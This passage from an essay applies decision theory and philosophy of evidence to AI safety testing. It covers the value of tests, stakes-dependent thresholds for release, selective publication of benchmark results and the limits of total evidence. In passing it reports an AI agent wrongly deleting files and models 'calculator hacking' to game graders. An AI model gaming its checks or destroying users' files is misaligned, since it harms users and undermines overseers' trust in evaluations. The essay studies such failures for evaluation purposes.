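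The developer should therefore not stop just because the next test looks worthless by itself. She has to compare whole plans, including what she would do after each possible result. Further testing can't be worth more to her than a perfect test. After the clean first test, a perfect test would be worth about $1.16 million, because it would save her the $100 million loss in the 1.2% of cases where the model is bad. If every possible further test costs more than that, she should stop.

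This limit applies to all evidence relevant to the decision, including interviews with the training team and a trial release to a few customers. Repeating the first test a thousand times might be worth nothing, but a different method that catches the bad models it missed could be worth close to the full $1.16 million.

### How the stakes set the standard of proof

The 9.1% line depends on what the developer could gain and lose. The table shows how the value of one test changes with the loss from releasing a bad model, when everything else stays the same.

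| Loss from a bad release ($ million) | Release if credence that it is bad is below | Without the test | After no flag | After a flag | Value of the test ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Release | Release | Release | 0 |
| 100 | 9.1% | Release | Release | Withhold | 3.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | 0 |

In the first case, even a flag would not justify withholding the model. In the last case, a clean result lowers the credence that the model is bad from 5% to 1.2%, which is still too high to justify releasing it. Eagle distinguishes the overall support for a hypothesis, which is its probability on the total evidence, from the extra support that a piece of evidence adds. A test can add a lot of extra support and still leave the overall support too low for the decision. Two independent clean results would lower the credence to 0.3%, which would justify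 releasing the model even with a possible loss of $1 billion.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this kind of judgement is part of science itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and Rudner concluded that scientists can't manage it without making value judgements.

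Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decisions to others. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a scientist who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it.

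Jeffrey's advice works well for reporting evaluations. If a developer publishes a test's result together with its detection and false-alarm rates, all three decision-makers in the table can use it with their own priors and thresholds. A developer who reports only "safe" has already applied somebody's threshold, and readers may not know whose.

However, evaluators can't leave every value judgement to their readers. Before they have any results, they must decide which harms to test for, what counts as a failure and when to stop. A company that considers only its own losses might put the cost of a bad release at $100 million when the cost to everyone affected would be $1 billion. It would then stop after one clean test, which isn't enough when everyone's losses are counted.

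The number of assumptions in a safety argument matters too. Suppes proved that if an argument is valid and each of its n premises has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − nε. With ten premises that are each 99% probable, this guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 90% probable. If the premises are independent, the guarantee rises to 90.4%. Neither is enough for the developer, who needs at least 90.9%. She would have to strengthen some premises or find other evidence for the conclusion.

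### Evidence that someone has selected

Carnap's rule applies to the evidence available to a particular person or community. A developer, a regulator and a customer may have different evidence about the same model, so all three can follow the rule and still disagree. The rule doesn't require the developer to share her evidence with the others.

Suppose a customer starts with a 5% credence that a model is bad, and the developer publishes a clean result from the test described above. If the developer ran the test once and would have published any result, the customer's credence should fall to 1.2%. But suppose the developer was prepared to run up to ten independent versions of the test and publish the first clean result. A good model would almost certainly produce at least one clean result, but so would 89% of bad ones. The customer's credence should therefore fall only to about 4.5%.

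The published result is the same in both cases. The customer's total evidence also includes how the result reached her, and ignoring that can be expensive. Suppose she would gain $10 million by using a good model and lose $300 million by using a bad one. She should use the model only if her credence that it is bad is below 3.2%, so without any published result she should decline. If she takes the clean result at face value, she will use the model, with an expected loss of about $3.9 million. Free evidence has made her worse off because she updated on it incorrectly, which violates one of Good's conditions.

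Developers sometimes choose among results in this way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the voting site Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Developers could choose which variants' scores to make public. Even if the variants were equally good, sampling error would tend to make the best of 27 scores higher than a typical one. More votes for each variant would reduce that error, but readers would still need to know how many variants the company had tried.

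Other omissions make published figures hard to use. For example, the report of a "handful" of file deletions by GPT-5.6 doesn't give the number of sessions they came from. OpenAI has also published unfavourable results, including that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming no change. Readers can give that result more weight because the researchers fixed the forecasts in advance, which left them less freedom to choose what to report.

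A developer's silence can also be evidence. Suppose the customer thinks there is an even chance that the developer ran the test once, and knows that the developer would publish only a clean result. If the developer publishes nothing, her credence that the model is bad should rise from 5% to about 8%. If she knew that the developer had run the test, the same silence should raise it to 29.6%.

Developers may have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Real conversations contain personal information, and publishing test items makes leaks more likely. Schurz gives the example of instructions for building a bomb, which might be useful to each person who received them, by that person's own standards, but could still make society worse off if published. A developer could make the same argument for withholding the details of a test of weapons knowledge. That argument wouldn't justify hiding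 that the test took place, or refusing to show the result to a regulator who can keep it confidential. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so outside evaluators can sometimes use evidence beyond their own tests.

Even with full access, nobody can use all the evidence. A company may have logs from a million sessions, but reading them takes time, so they aren't free evidence in Good's sense. A reviewer can read a random sample and state how she chose it. This falls short of the ideal of total evidence, but she can calculate the sampling error, which she couldn't do if someone had picked the sessions for reasons she didn't know.

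### Is "all possible evidence" well defined?

For a fixed language model that only reads and writes text, we can define all possible behavioural evidence exactly. It is the probability of every response to every possible input. The number of possible inputs is finite because the model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could ever try more than a negligible share.

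In one respect, evidence about AI models can come closer to the ideal than evidence about people. A tester can restore a model and its simulated files to the same state as often as she likes, whereas nobody can rerun the next 15 years of Jones's life from the same starting point. She can therefore estimate the response probabilities for any single input as precisely as her budget allows.

The definition is less clear for an agent at work. Whether an agent has wrongly deleted a file depends on facts outside its input, such as what the owner wanted. The situations it will face also depend on tools and software that don't exist yet, so we can't list them in advance. A claim about "all situations" is therefore indefinite until someone says which ones it covers. An operator can make the list definite by restricting the agent to certain tools and permissions, but the list may still be too long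 to test.

Two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in every situation may still predict different internal activity. Anyone who claims that no possible evidence could separate two hypotheses should therefore state which measurements the claim covers.

Suppes pointed out that conditional probabilities describe how a person's credences should change among possibilities she has already distinguished, but don't explain how she should form a new concept. When researchers introduce a new category of failure, they change the list of possible results as well as the probabilities on it. OpenAI's graders, for example, could count "calculator hacking" only after someone had noticed that models did it. A tester who has kept full transcripts can count a new kind of failure in her old runs. If she has kept only the passes and fails, she will have to rerun the tests, and the company may already have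 withdrawn that version of the model.
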